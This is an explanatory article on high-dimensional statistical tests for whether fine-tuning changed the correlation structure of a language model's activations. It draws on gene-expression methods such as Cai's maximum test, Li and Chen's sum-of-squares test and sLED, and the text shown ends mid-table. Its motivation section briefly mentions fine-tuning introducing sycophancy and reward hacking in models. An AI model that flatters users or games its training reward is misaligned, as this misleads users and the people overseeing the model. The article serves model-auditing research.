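# Testing whether fine-tuning changed the correlation structure of a model's activations

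## Activations, correlation matrices and what a sparse change means

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network, usually on a much smaller set of examples and with a narrower aim, such as following instructions or refusing dangerous requests. It changes the network's weights, and therefore the internal signals the network computes when it reads a text. One way to detect a change in these signals is to measure how closely they rise and fall together before and after fine-tuning, then test whether the two sets of measurements differ by more than chance would explain. Statisticians who study gene expression and brain scans have developed tests for such comparisons. These tests gain sensitivity by assuming that the difference is sparse, meaning that it is confined to a small part of the data. Nobody appears to have published a study applying them to two versions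 of a language model, and whether they would work there depends on what form the changes from fine-tuning take.

The practical motive is auditing, where someone has to decide whether a fine-tuned model is safe to release. The auditor can question the model and read its answers, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, points out that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent. The survey adds that many worrying behaviours arise during fine-tuning, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (earning the training reward without doing the intended task). *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that when the change is subtle and depends on context, the auditor has to search for triggering contexts that may be rare or that nobody anticipated.

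This is why researchers are interested in model diffing, the study of how a model's internal representations and circuitry change during fine-tuning. Older comparison measures, such as canonical correlation analysis, mostly return a score for how similar two networks are. An auditor wants to test whether the model's internals changed, with a known rate of false alarms, and then find where they changed, which is called localisation.

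### Units and checkpoints

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design behind current chat assistants, each token passes through a stack of layers. Each layer represents the token as a list of numbers called its activation vector. A unit is one coordinate of that vector.

The units that matter here are the neurons of the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) and the coordinates of the residual stream. Each layer contains an MLP, which multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the MLP neurons. The residual stream starts as the token's initial vector, and every component of every layer adds its output to it. Its coordinates have no nonlinear function of their own.

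A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Comparing two checkpoints unit by unit makes sense only if they share the same starting weights, so that unit 5 in both developed from the same original unit. In networks trained from different random starting weights, similar neurons may be in different positions.

A fine-tuned model was not necessarily trained from the weights released under its base model's name. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports that the released fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, has a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main release of its base model across all 112 weight matrices, where 1 would mean the weights point the same way. The fine-tuned version has a similarity of 0.995 with an intermediate checkpoint of the base model, published as a separate branch. The mismatch is easy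 to miss because, by one common measure of rank, the difference between the two unrelated sets of weights looks like an ordinary fine-tuning update.

### Covariance and correlation

Suppose a layer has p units, and an analyst feeds the model n tokens of text and stores the activation of every unit at every token. Write x_tj for the activation of unit j at token t, and m_j for that unit's mean over all the tokens. The covariance of units j and k, and their correlation, are

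```
s_jk = (1/n) × sum over t of (x_tj − m_j)(x_tk − m_k)

r_jk = s_jk / √(s_jj × s_kk)
```

The covariance is positive when the two units tend to lie above their means on the same tokens. The correlation is the covariance divided by both units' standard deviations, so it lies between −1 and 1. The covariance matrix and the correlation matrix are p-by-p grids of these values for all pairs of units. Both are symmetric, and every diagonal entry of the correlation matrix is 1 because each unit correlates perfectly with itself. If a unit never varies, such as a neuron that stays at zero throughout the sample, its standard deviation is zero and its correlations are undefined. *Testing Hypotheses regarding Covariance and Correlation matrices with the R package CovCorTest* (Sattler and Jedhoff, 2025) therefore requires positive variances for its correlation tests but not for its covariance tests.

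Some changes leave a correlation matrix exactly as it was. Let fine-tuning multiply each unit by a positive constant a_j and add a constant b_j, so that the new activation is y_j = a_j x_j + b_j. Then

```
cov(y_j, y_k)  = a_j a_k cov(x_j, x_k)
corr(y_j, y_k) = a_j a_k cov(x_j, x_k) / (a_j sd(x_j) × a_k sd(x_k)) = corr(x_j, x_k)
```

The added constants drop out because they move each unit's mean by the same amount as its values, and the multipliers cancel when the covariance is divided by the standard deviations. A neuron that fires twice as strongly on every token after fine-tuning keeps all its correlations. Its variance quadruples and its covariances with other units double, so a covariance matrix shows the rescaling. Neither matrix shows an added constant, so an analyst who suspects that fine-tuning added the same vector to every activation has to compare the means directly.

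The word "covariance" can mislead here. *Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation* (2026) uses it, with a footnote, for the average of the raw products x_tj x_tk, without subtracting the means. That quantity equals the covariance plus m_j m_k, so unlike the covariance, it changes when a unit's mean shifts.

Statisticians usually count scale invariance as an advantage. Sattler and Pauly (2022) argue for correlation matrices because changing the unit of measurement can completely change a covariance matrix, and Zou, Yang and colleagues, in *Structural Testing of High-dimensional Correlation Matrices*, also attribute the importance of correlation matrices to their scale invariance. This argument applies only partly to a neural network, where a neuron's scale is not an arbitrary choice of unit. The next matrix multiplies the neuron's activation by fixed weights, so doubling the activation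 doubles its effect. But if fine-tuning also halved those weights, the output would not change. A covariance test detects the doubling in both cases, while a correlation test detects it in neither.

### Testing for a difference

R_A is the correlation matrix before fine-tuning, and R_B is the one after. The differential matrix D is R_B − R_A or the corresponding difference of covariance matrices. *Testing High Dimensional Covariance Matrices, with Application to Detecting Schizophrenia Risk Genes* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2016) defines it with covariance matrices. The global null hypothesis is that every entry of D would be zero if the matrices were computed from unlimited text. Matrices computed from a finite sample always differ a little, so a test rejects the null only when the difference is larger than sampling error would plausibly produce. A test's power is the probability that it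 rejects the null when a given real difference exists.

The obvious procedure is mass-univariate testing, which tests each pairwise correlation separately and then corrects for the number of tests. A layer of p units has p(p−1)/2 pairs, so a layer of 768 units, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, requires 294,528 tests. An MLP layer of 3,072 neurons has four times as many units and requires 4,717,056 tests, about 16 times as many.

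At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 294,528 tests on a model that had not changed would produce about 14,700 false findings. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. It controls the family-wise error, which is the probability of at least one false finding across all the tests. For 768 units, the threshold becomes 0.05 / 294,528, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, and an observed difference has to exceed about 5.2 standard errors instead of 1.96.

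The Bonferroni correction greatly reduces power. If a pair's correlation really changed by three standard errors, a single test would detect the change about 85 per cent of the time, but after the correction the chance is a little over 1 per cent. Faran, Peer and colleagues (2021) had the same problem with far fewer tests in *Addressing the Between-Group Comparison Problem*, where none of the 3,655 pairwise tests between 86 brain regions remained significant after correction.

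A less strict standard is the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all the findings reported. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 0.05 / m, and reports the k pairs with the smallest p-values. The threshold is considerably looser than Bonferroni's if thousands of pairs changed, but the same if only one did, because k is then 1.

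Two correlations that share a unit are both computed from that unit's activations, so their errors are related. Talbot, Hwang and colleagues (2026) note in *scikit-covtest*, a software package for covariance tests, that Benjamini–Hochberg is valid for independent tests and for a certain kind of positive dependence. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version is valid under any dependence, but its threshold is stricter by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of tests and is about thirteen for 294,528 tests.

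All these calculations need a count of independent observations, called replicates. In a medical study, a replicate might be a patient. For a language model, it is more plausibly a text than a token, because neighbouring tokens share a subject and a style. Treating each token as a replicate makes the standard errors too small and so produces too many false findings. To draw a conclusion about a fine-tuning method rather than one fine-tuned model, the analyst would need several training runs as replicates.

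Two checkpoints with different weights will almost always have correlation matrices that differ at least slightly, and a test will detect the difference given enough text, which is easy to obtain. The size and location of the difference therefore matter more to an auditor than the rejection of the global null.

### Three kinds of sparse change

"Sparse" can mean that few pairs changed, that few units changed, or that the change lies along few directions. An invented layer of four units shows how far apart these are. Before fine-tuning, every pair correlates at 0.5:

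```
R_A =   1.0   0.5   0.5   0.5
        0.5   1.0   0.5   0.5
        0.5   0.5   1.0   0.5
        0.5   0.5   0.5   1.0
```

In an entry-sparse change, only a few pairs have a different correlation. Suppose the correlation of units 1 and 2 falls to 0.2 and everything else stays the same:

```
D_12 = D_21 = −0.3      (every other entry of D is zero)
```

Of the six pairs, only the correlation between units 1 and 2 has changed. Both units' correlations with units 3 and 4 are the same as before, so it would be misleading to say that unit 1 itself changed.

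In a variable-sparse change, only a few units changed, but each altered its whole row and column of correlations. Suppose fine-tuning adds noise to unit 2 that has nothing to do with the other units. The noise dilutes whatever unit 2 had in common with them, and all three of its correlations fall from 0.5 to, say, 0.3:

```
D =     0    −0.2    0     0
      −0.2     0   −0.2  −0.2
        0    −0.2    0     0
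        0    −0.2    0     0
```

In the example above, a change to one unit altered half the correlations in the matrix. In a layer of 768 units, one changed unit alters 767 correlations, and ten changed units alter 7,625, about 2.6 per cent of the total. Faran and colleagues therefore estimate one number per variable, the perturbation parameter alpha, which multiplies that variable's correlations. Alpha is 1 for an unchanged variable and 0.6 for unit 2 in the example. A layer of 768 units then needs 768 tests, one per unit, instead of 294,528, one per pair.

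Mohan, London and colleagues (2013), in *Node-Based Learning of Multiple Gaussian Graphical Models*, also distinguish differences in individual links from differences in whole variables. They use inverse covariance matrices, whose entries describe how two variables relate when all the others are held fixed. A disturbance to variable j again fills row j and column j of the difference, as the survey *Joint Gaussian Graphical Model Estimation* (2021) describes. Mohan and colleagues call the approach by variables more powerful because it makes fuller use of prior assumptions, but this advantage depends on those assumptions being true.

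In a low-rank change, the change lies along one or a few directions in the space of activations, and a direction may involve every unit. Suppose that on each token fine-tuning adds some amount of the vector v = (½, ½, −½, −½) to the activations. Let the amount vary from token to token with a variance of 0.8, independently of what the units were doing before. If each unit had a variance of 1 at the start, the covariance of units j and k changes by 0.8 × v_j × v_k:

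```
D (covariance)  =    0.2    0.2   −0.2   −0.2
                     0.2    0.2   −0.2   −0.2
                    −0.2   −0.2    0.2    0.2
                    −0.2   −0.2    0.2    0.2
```

No entry is zero, yet every row is the same row up to its sign, which is what it means for the matrix to have rank one. All four variances have risen to 1.2, and dividing by the new standard deviations gives the difference in correlations:

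```
D (correlation) =    0      0.08  −0.25  −0.25
                     0.08   0     −0.25  −0.25
                    −0.25  −0.25   0      0.08
                    −0.25  −0.25   0.08   0
```

All six pairs have changed, and because of the division, the change is no longer exactly rank one. A low-rank change is therefore easiest to recognise in the covariance matrix. The categories also partly overlap. A single changed unit gives a matrix of rank two, which is also low-rank, but its two directions are concentrated on that unit and its partners. A small block, in which a few units change their correlations only with one another, affects few pairs and also has a dominant direction confined to those units. Zhu and colleagues built their test for that situation.

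The kind of change determines which summary of D is easiest to distinguish from noise. Talbot and colleagues illustrate this with ten variables that are uncorrelated under the null. They compare a change that gives a single pair a correlation of 0.9 with one that gives every pair a correlation of 0.134. The sum of squared entries is the same for both. The largest entry is 6.7 times larger for the single-pair change, while the operator norm, which measures the largest change along any one direction, is 1.3 times larger for the spread-out change. A test on the largest entry therefore suits the single-pair change and would probably miss the spread-out one.

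### Distributed representations and the choice of coordinates

The kind of change to expect depends on how a network stores what it has learned. In a distributed representation, many units carry each concept, and each unit takes part in many concepts. Researchers had already described such representations when Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that networks can learn them. Barez and colleagues report that individual neurons in current models often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to people. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has units. Barez and colleagues stress that this hypothesis is unproven and that neurons can respond to several concepts without superposition.

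A test that looks for a few changed pairs works poorly when a representation is distributed across many units. Suppose 768 units are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, and fine-tuning strengthens one concept whose direction spreads evenly over all of them, doubling the variance along that direction. Each covariance then changes by only 1/768, or 0.0013. With 10,000 independent observations from each checkpoint, the standard error of each difference is about 0.014, roughly ten times the change. No single pair would reveal the change, but an auditor who already knew the direction would almost certainly detect the doubled variance.

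A change in only a few units is more plausible among MLP neurons than among the coordinates of the residual stream. The nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each neuron separately, which makes the individual neurons natural axes for describing the layer. Barez and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The residual stream has no comparable natural axes, so a concept may lie along any direction in it. Even among MLP neurons, a sparse change is uncertain because some neurons serve several concepts.

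An analyst can also change the coordinates, for example by describing activations in terms of features instead of neurons. Features are directions that a dictionary method learns from the activations and that researchers interpret as concepts. The best-known dictionary method, the sparse autoencoder, approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. If fine-tuning altered a few features, a change that involves every neuron could become variable-sparse when the features are the variables.

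If we take v as one axis of the four-unit layer and three directions at right angles to it as the others, the covariance difference has one non-zero entry instead of sixteen, a rise of 0.8 in the variance along v. Only the covariance matrix shows this change. The correlation matrix in the new coordinates stays the same, because the coordinate along v is uncorrelated with the other three both before and after fine-tuning. If it had been correlated with them, all its correlations would have shrunk by the same factor, which is exactly the one-variable pattern that Faran and colleagues look for.

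## Gene-expression networks: testing the largest single difference

Geneticists compare covariance matrices to find genes whose relationships with other genes change in a disease. A gene-expression study measures how active thousands of genes are in a tissue sample from each patient. Genes that work together tend to be active in the same patients, and an illness can remove the correlation between two of them without changing the average activity of either. For a language model, units correspond to genes, texts to patients, and the two checkpoints to healthy and diseased tissue.

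Gene-expression studies often have thousands of genes but fewer than a hundred patients in each group. The classical likelihood ratio test for equal covariance matrices fails in such studies because its statistic becomes infinite or undefined once there are more variables than replicates (Li and Chen, 2012, *Two Sample Tests for High-Dimensional Covariance Matrices*). *Two-Sample Covariance Matrix Testing and Support Recovery* (Cai, Liu and Xia, 2013) proposed a test for differences confined to a few entries of the covariance matrices, and it works with few replicates.

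### The maximum test and its threshold

A sample covariance is an average of products, one product per observation, so its sampling error depends on how much these products vary. Some pairs of variables have much noisier covariances than others. Cai and colleagues therefore divide each squared difference by an estimate of its own sampling variance, and take the largest result as the test statistic:

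```
θ_ij = variance of (x_i − m_i)(x_j − m_j) across observations

M_ij = (s_ij,A − s_ij,B)² / (θ_ij,A / n_A + θ_ij,B / n_B)

M    = the largest M_ij over all i ≤ j
```

Each M_ij is the squared difference in units of standard errors, so a covariance that moved by three standard errors has an M_ij of 9. The case i = j compares the two variances of a single variable. With natural logarithms and a false-alarm rate of α, the test rejects the global null if

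```
M ≥ 4 log p − log log p + q

q = −log(8π) − 2 log log(1/(1 − α))      (2.72 for α = 0.05)
```

The threshold follows from counting false alarms. When nothing has changed, each M_ij is roughly the square of a standard normal variable, which exceeds a large value t with probability about √(2/(πt)) × e^(−t/2). With about p²/2 entries and t = 4 log p − log log p + x, the expected number of entries above t approaches e^(−x/2)/√(8π) as p grows. When such entries are rare and nearly independent, the probability that there are none is e^(−λ), where λ is that expected number. Setting this probability to 0.95 and solving for x gives q.

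For a layer of 768 units, the threshold is 26.58 − 1.89 + 2.72 = 27.40, so the test rejects only if some covariance differs by at least 5.23 standard errors. A Bonferroni correction over all the pairs and the 768 variances gives almost the same threshold, 27.36. The maximum test is therefore mass-univariate testing with a threshold calibrated for all the entries together. It uses only the largest difference, so it does not pool evidence across pairs. If a hundred pairs each changed by two standard errors, the test would reject only about 11 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent if nothing had changed.

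The test can reliably detect changes as small as order √(log p / n). Cai and colleagues prove that its power approaches 1 if at least one covariance differs by 4√(log p) standard errors, and that no test with the same false-alarm rate can improve on this order for sparse changes. Because of the logarithm, the threshold grows slowly with the number of units, rising only from 5.23 to 5.72 standard errors for a layer of 3,072 neurons. The number of texts has a much larger effect. For uncorrelated units with a variance of 1, the observed covariance difference has to exceed 0.23 with 1,000 independent texts per checkpoint and 0.074 with 10,000.

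### Finding the changed pairs

After a rejection, the M_ij values also show where the matrices differ, which statisticians call support recovery. Cai and colleagues mark a pair as changed if its M_ij is at least 4 log p, and a variance as changed if its M_ii is at least 2 log p. If every real difference is at least 4√(log p) standard errors, the probability that this rule marks exactly the right entries approaches 1 as n and p grow. With a constant below 4 for the pairs, the rule would also mark pairs that had not changed.

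The limit is a poor guide for a layer of ordinary width. For 768 unchanged units, 4 log p is 26.6, slightly below the 5 per cent threshold, and the chance of marking at least one false pair is about 7 per cent. The cut-off for variances, 2 log p, is looser, and the chance of marking at least one false variance is about 19 per cent. Cai and colleagues also give a version that controls the family-wise error, but it keeps this cut-off for variances. An analyst with a layer of this size would need to use a stricter cut-off for the variances or leave them out.

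The simulations had 100 observations per group and 50 changed entries. The score measured the overlap between the marked entries and the truly changed ones, where 1 means a perfect match. In the first of the four designs, the average score fell from 0.97 with 50 variables to 0.64 with 800. If all the marked entries were correct, a score of 0.64 would mean the rule had found about 41 per cent of the changes.

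The real data came from 52 patients with prostate tumours and 50 without. To limit the computing, the analysis kept only the 5,000 of the 12,600 genes whose average activity differed most between the groups. The test rejected equal covariance matrices with a p-value of 0.0058, which corresponds to a largest difference of about 6.2 standard errors among 12.5 million entries. Comparing variances alone picked out 21 genes. The support-recovery rule, which also uses the covariances, picked out 43, and its version with a family-wise error rate of 10 per cent picked out 52.

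The p-value depends on how a standardised difference is distributed about six standard errors from zero, and about 50 patients per group is a small sample for approximating the distribution that far out. For light-tailed data, the proof requires log p, where p is the number of variables, to be small compared with n^(1/5), but here log p is 8.5 and n^(1/5) is 2.2. In the simulations, however, the false-alarm rate stayed close to 5 per cent with 60 normally distributed observations per group and 800 variables.

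### Adding up the squares

Li and Chen instead estimate the sum of all the squared entries of the differential matrix. Simply squaring and adding the observed differences would give too large a total, because sampling error makes every square positive. They avoid this by multiplying terms from different observations, whose errors are independent and cancel on average. Their statistic T then has a mean of zero under the null, and its standard deviation is approximately

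```
2 × (1/n_A + 1/n_B) × (sum of s_jk² over all j and k)
```

The test rejects at the 5 per cent level if T exceeds 1.645 of these standard deviations.

The two tests have very different strengths. Suppose a layer has 768 uncorrelated, normally distributed units with equal variances, and the analyst uses the same large number of texts for each checkpoint. The table shows how many standard errors each affected covariance has to change by for a test to reject half the time.

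| What changed | Maximum test | Sum-of-squares test |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | 5.2 | 36 |
| All 767 covariances of one unit | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| All 294,528 pairs | 0.66 | 0.07 |

A single changed pair adds one large term to the sum, but the sum also contains the noise from all the other entries. If every pair changed slightly, the small terms add up in the sum, while the largest difference hardly changes. The sum-of-squares test is more sensitive than the maximum test even when only one unit changed, if all of that unit's covariances changed. Expecting only a few units to change is therefore not enough reason for an auditor to choose the maximum test.

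Published simulations show the same contrast. In Cai and colleagues' first design, four pairs among 800 variables changed, and each group had 100 observations. The maximum test rejected the null hypothesis 93 per cent of the time, and Li and Chen's test rejected it 7 per cent of the time. Li and Chen simulated a change in every variable's variance and in its covariances with its nearest neighbours. With 50 observations per group, their test's power was 75 per cent for 32 variables and 85 per cent for 700. Most entries of the matrix stayed the same, but the number of changed entries and the noise in their test's sum both grew in proportion to the number of variables.

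The sum-of-squares test would also usually detect the earlier example of one strengthened concept spread evenly over 768 units, which changed each covariance by only 0.0013. The squared changes add up to 1, and with 10,000 texts per checkpoint the standard deviation of T is about 0.31. Even without the auditor knowing the concept's direction, the test would reject about 94 per cent of the time, compared with less than 6 per cent for the maximum test.

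This works because T stays the same under any rotation of the axes, so it does not matter whether the change aligns with individual neurons. For the same reason, T does not show which neurons changed. The maximum test's result, by contrast, depends on the choice of coordinates.

Strong correlations that existed before fine-tuning can remove the advantage of the sum. If all 768 units correlated at 0.5, the sum of squared covariances would be 148,032 instead of 768, and the noise in T would be 193 times as large. One direction would also carry half of the total variance, which violates a condition for Li and Chen's threshold.

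### Faint changes in a moderate number of pairs

A change may involve too many pairs, each too weakly, for the maximum test, and still too few for the sum. For this case, Chen, Guo and Qiu (2019), in *Multi-Level Thresholding Test for High Dimensional Covariance Matrices*, add up only the entries that exceed a cut-off:

```
T(s) = sum of those M_ij that exceed 4 s log p,   with s between 0 and 1
```

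Suppose a hundred pairs in the invented layer changed by three standard errors each. The maximum test would reject about 73 per cent of the time and the sum-of-squares test about 32 per cent. In an unchanged layer, about 19 entries, give or take four, would exceed a cut-off of four standard errors (s = 0.6) by chance. The real changes would raise the expected number to about 35. Summing only the entries above the cut-off removes most of the noise while still combining evidence across pairs.

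The best cut-off depends on how many pairs changed and by how much, which the analyst does not know. Chen and colleagues therefore standardise T(s) at every cut-off in a range, take the largest value, and set the rejection threshold high enough to allow for this search. They study cases where the number of changed entries is less than the square root of the total, which is 543 for a layer of 768 units. They show that their test can detect the faint changes they consider when the sum-of-squares test has no useful power.

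Their comparison with the maximum test overstates the theoretical advantage of thresholding. They assume that the maximum test needs a difference of 4√(log p) standard errors, or 10.3 for 768 units, while their own test can work below 2√(log p), or 5.2. But Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2015) prove in *Comparing Large Covariance Matrices under Weak Conditions on the Dependence Structure* that a version of the maximum test needs only slightly more than 2√(log p). The advantage of thresholding disappears as the number of changed pairs falls towards one.

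The multi-level test also assumes that the variables can be ordered so that those far apart are almost independent. Genes that form small separate groups satisfy this assumption, but neurons in a distributed representation may not.

### Replacing the formula with a bootstrap

The formula for the maximum test's threshold has a similar weakness. Cai and colleagues assume that the largest eigenvalue of each correlation matrix, which measures the variance along its dominant direction, stays bounded as the number of variables grows. When all pairs correlate at 0.5, though, this eigenvalue grows from 2.5 for four units to 384.5 for 768. Chang and colleagues object that genes in the same pathway are often highly correlated and that some gene sets contain thousands of genes. They also note that the distribution of the maximum approaches its theoretical limit very slowly.

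Chang and colleagues compute the threshold from the data with a bootstrap, which simulates sampling error by randomly reweighting the observations. For each observation and each pair of variables, the analyst calculates how far the product of the two centred values lies from the average product. The analyst then draws one random number per observation from a standard normal distribution, multiplies all of that observation's deviations by it, and recomputes the largest standardised difference. After many repetitions (1,500 in their simulations), the threshold is the 95th percentile of these maxima.

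The random multipliers average zero, so the recomputed differences contain only noise even if the two matrices differ. Each multiplier applies to every pair at once, which preserves the dependence between the errors of different pairs. The method therefore assumes nothing about the structure of the covariance matrices, but it does require that the data's tails not be too heavy.

Chang and colleagues measured false-alarm rates on heavy-tailed data with 1,000 variables and 45 observations per group. At a nominal 5 per cent, the rates in one design were 0.7 per cent for the formula, 3.2 per cent for the bootstrap and 31 per cent for Li and Chen's test. On data built from variables that were zero 85 per cent of the time, the bootstrap's rate reached 9.4 per cent with 500 variables, but it fell to 5.0 per cent with groups of 60 and 80. A neuron that is zero on most tokens may cause similar trouble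 in small samples.

Chang and colleagues then compared 88 asthma patients with 20 healthy controls on 3,290 gene sets, each containing 11 to 8,070 genes with a shared function or location. At a false discovery rate of 2.5 per cent, the bootstrap test found different covariance matrices in 969 sets, the formula-based maximum test in 524 and the sum-of-squares test in 290. Only the bootstrap test found a difference in one set of genes for proteins embedded in the cell's outer membrane. Chang and colleagues consider this set important because earlier research had linked it to an interaction between two enzymes in severe asthma. That link makes the finding plausible, but the larger count alone does not show that the bootstrap test is more accurate, because nobody knows how many of the 969 sets really differ.

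### Correlations instead of covariances

All these tests compare covariances, so they can reject when fine-tuning has only made a neuron fire twice as strongly. Dividing each unit's activations by its standard deviation before running the maximum test would remove the rescaling, but it would make the standard errors wrong. For two normally distributed units with correlation r, the squared standard error of a sample correlation is about (1 − r²)²/n, while the covariance formula gives (1 + r²)/n. At r = 0.8, the formula's standard error is about 3.6 times too large, so the test would miss many real changes.

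Cai and Zhang (2014), in *Inference for High-dimensional Differential Correlation Matrices*, work with correlations directly. They estimate the difference between the two correlation matrices and set its small entries to zero, using cut-offs that adapt to the data. Only the difference has to be approximately sparse, so the method could suit two checkpoints in which most units are correlated but few of the correlations changed. In their simulations, the estimator did significantly better than two methods that estimate each correlation matrix separately. In breast cancer data, it identified several genes, some of which other research had already linked to the disease. They also propose a test for sparse differences in correlation.

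A list of changed pairs can fail to show a larger pattern among them. *Gene co-expression changes underlying the functional connectomic alterations in Alzheimer's disease* applied an adaptive-thresholding estimator of this kind to 946 genes, comparing brain regions related to the disease with unrelated regions. It then searched the non-zero entries for groups of genes whose correlations with one another had consistently changed. Such a group forms a block in the differential matrix, and its many small changes could together provide strong evidence even if none passed the cut-off alone. Zhu and colleagues expected changes of this kind in schizophrenia, with small deviations among hundreds of genes.

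## Schizophrenia gene data: testing for a small block of changed variables

Zhu and colleagues built the sparse-leading-eigenvalue-driven test, or sLED, to detect a block of weak changes. It is meant for cases with too many weak changes for the maximum test and too few for the sum-of-squares test. They expected schizophrenia to be such a case because earlier studies had traced the risk to small effects from many hundreds of the about 20,000 genes.

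### The leading eigenvalue of the difference

sLED looks for the direction along which the variance changed most between the two groups. A direction v is a list of p weights, one per variable, whose squares add up to 1. Multiplying each variable by its weight and adding the results gives one number per observation. The variance of that number differs between the groups by

```
v'Dv = sum over all i and j of v_i × v_j × D_ij
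```

where D is the differential matrix. The largest value over all directions is the leading eigenvalue of D. Variances can also fall, so the test calculates the leading eigenvalue of −D too and keeps the larger of the two.

In Zhu and colleagues' toy example, D equals δ for every pair in a block of s variables, including each variable paired with itself, and zero everywhere else. The best direction gives each variable in the block a weight of 1/√s:

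```
largest entry       =  δ
leading eigenvalue  =  s² entries × (1/√s)² × δ  =  sδ
```

For a block of 20 variables, the eigenvalue is 20 times the largest entry, but the sampling error grows much less. If the variables were uncorrelated with equal variances and the analyst already knew the block, the error in the eigenvalue would be 1.4 times the error in a single covariance.

In practice the analyst has to search for the block, and with many variables some directions show a large change by chance. Berthet and Rigollet discuss this problem for a single covariance matrix in *Optimal detection of sparse principal components in high dimension* (2013). For 100 observations of 500 uncorrelated variables, each with variance 1, the formula they cite gives a largest sample eigenvalue of about 10.5, although the true value is 1.

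sLED therefore allows only directions with at most R non-zero weights. This links it to sparse principal component analysis, which looks for directions of high variance that involve few variables. sLED runs the same search on the difference between two covariance matrices.

The restriction reduces the noise but does not remove it. A layer of 768 units contains about 10³⁹ groups of 20, and by chance some will seem to have changed. The noise in the restricted eigenvalue is of order √(R log p / n). If R equals the block size s, the signal sδ exceeds this noise when δ is larger than order √(log p / (ns)). The maximum test needs a δ of order √(log p / n), so the restricted eigenvalue can detect a change about √s times smaller.

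The table applies this to the invented layer of 768 uncorrelated units with variance 1, using 10,000 independent texts per checkpoint. It shows how large δ must be, in standard errors of a single covariance, for each test to reject half the time. The two eigenvalue rows are rough approximations.

| Test statistic | Block of 5 units | Block of 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single entry | 3.7 | 2.5 |
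| Sum of squares | 10 | 2.5 |
| Leading eigenvalue, any direction | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Leading eigenvalue, restricted to the block size | 2.4 | 1.1 |

For 20 units, the restricted eigenvalue improves on the maximum test by a factor of about 2.3. This is less than √20 ≈ 4.5 because there are 190 changed pairs, and the maximum test detects the change if any one of them crosses the threshold. The unrestricted eigenvalue does fairly well for 20 units and poorly for five.

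### The version a computer can run

The last row of the table assumes an exact search, which is feasible only for small problems. Berthet and Rigollet note that computing the restricted eigenvalue is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

sLED approximates the search by limiting the sum of the absolute weights to √R, instead of limiting how many weights are non-zero. A direction spread evenly over k variables has absolute weights that sum to √k, so the limit rules out even spreading over more than R variables. It still allows a few large weights alongside many tiny ones.

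Zhu and colleagues describe two algorithms. The first always converges to the best solution of a relaxed version of the problem, but it is slow with thousands of variables. The second, penalised matrix decomposition, keeps two copies of the direction and improves each in turn while holding the other fixed. It is much faster and usually works well, but it may miss the best direction. Zhu and colleagues use the second algorithm, after adding a constant to the diagonal of D so that the two copies agree.

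The approximation weakens what Zhu and colleagues can prove. The exact version detects an eigenvalue of order √(R log p / n), while the guarantee for the computable version requires one of order R√(log p / n). In the toy example, the second condition means that δ must be of order √(log p / n), as it must for the maximum test, so the advantage of a factor of √s is lost. They call this guarantee a "sanity check" for the worst case. They argue that the algorithm often returns directions with few non-zero weights, and that the result for the exact version then suggests how well the algorithm could perform. But that result also requires the sample size to be at least of order R⁵(log p)³. For R = 20, R⁵ alone is 3.2 million, so the theorem is a poor guide to studies with a few hundred patients.

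A better algorithm would probably not close the gap. Berthet and Rigollet show that a fast test with a substantially better guarantee would contradict a widely believed conjecture about the planted clique problem, which is to find a small, fully connected group hidden in a random network. Their result is for comparing one covariance matrix with a known one. Moen (2024), in *Minimax rates in variance and covariance changepoint testing*, studies a problem closer to sLED's, in which the covariance matrix changes at an unknown point in a sequence of observations. With enough observations, the exact sparse-eigenvalue test achieves the best possible rate, but the guarantee for the computable version requires a squared signal at least s times larger. The gap matters less when a change involves nearly all the variables, because the ordinary leading eigenvalue is then close to optimal and easy to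 compute.

### The p-value and the ranking of variables

The distribution of sLED's statistic under the null is difficult to derive, so Zhu and colleagues estimate it by permutation:

1. Compute the statistic from the two real groups.
2. Pool all the observations and divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the statistic again from the shuffled groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose statistic exceeds the real one.

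If the two groups have the same distribution, the labels carry no information, so the real statistic should look like one of the shuffled ones. This argument strictly requires the whole distributions to match, so the analyst should at least remove any difference in means first.

The direction that sLED finds also shows which variables contributed. Zhu and colleagues define a variable's leverage as its squared weight, so the leverages add to 1. In the toy example, each variable in the block has a leverage of 1/s and the others have a leverage of 0.

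Leverage is harder to interpret when only one variable changed. In the earlier four-unit example, unit 2's correlations with the other three units each fell by 0.2. Unit 2 has a leverage of 0.5 in the leading direction, but the other three each have 0.17, even though those units did not change.

Leverage ranks the variables but gives no error rate for any of them. The p-value applies only to the global null. Every direction has some non-zero weights, so sLED produces a ranking even if nothing changed. An analyst who reports the top 25 variables has no bound on how many are false findings.

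### Simulations

Zhu and colleagues tested sLED on simulated data with 100 observations per group and 100, 200 or 500 variables. They used four starting covariance structures. In the first, called "noisy diagonal", a random 5 per cent of pairs are correlated. In the second, variables are correlated within groups of ten. In the third, correlations weaken as the distance between variables increases. The fourth imitates the schizophrenia data.

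The simulations used two kinds of change. The block change altered every covariance among a tenth of the variables. The spiked change added variance along one direction involving a fifth of the variables, half of which carried nearly all the weight. The table shows the power with 500 normally distributed variables, estimated from 100 repetitions.

| Change | Starting structure | Maximum test | Sum-of-squares test | sLED |
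|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Noisy diagonal | 0.11 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Block | Groups of ten | 0.25 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Block | Fading with distance | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Block | Imitating gene data | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
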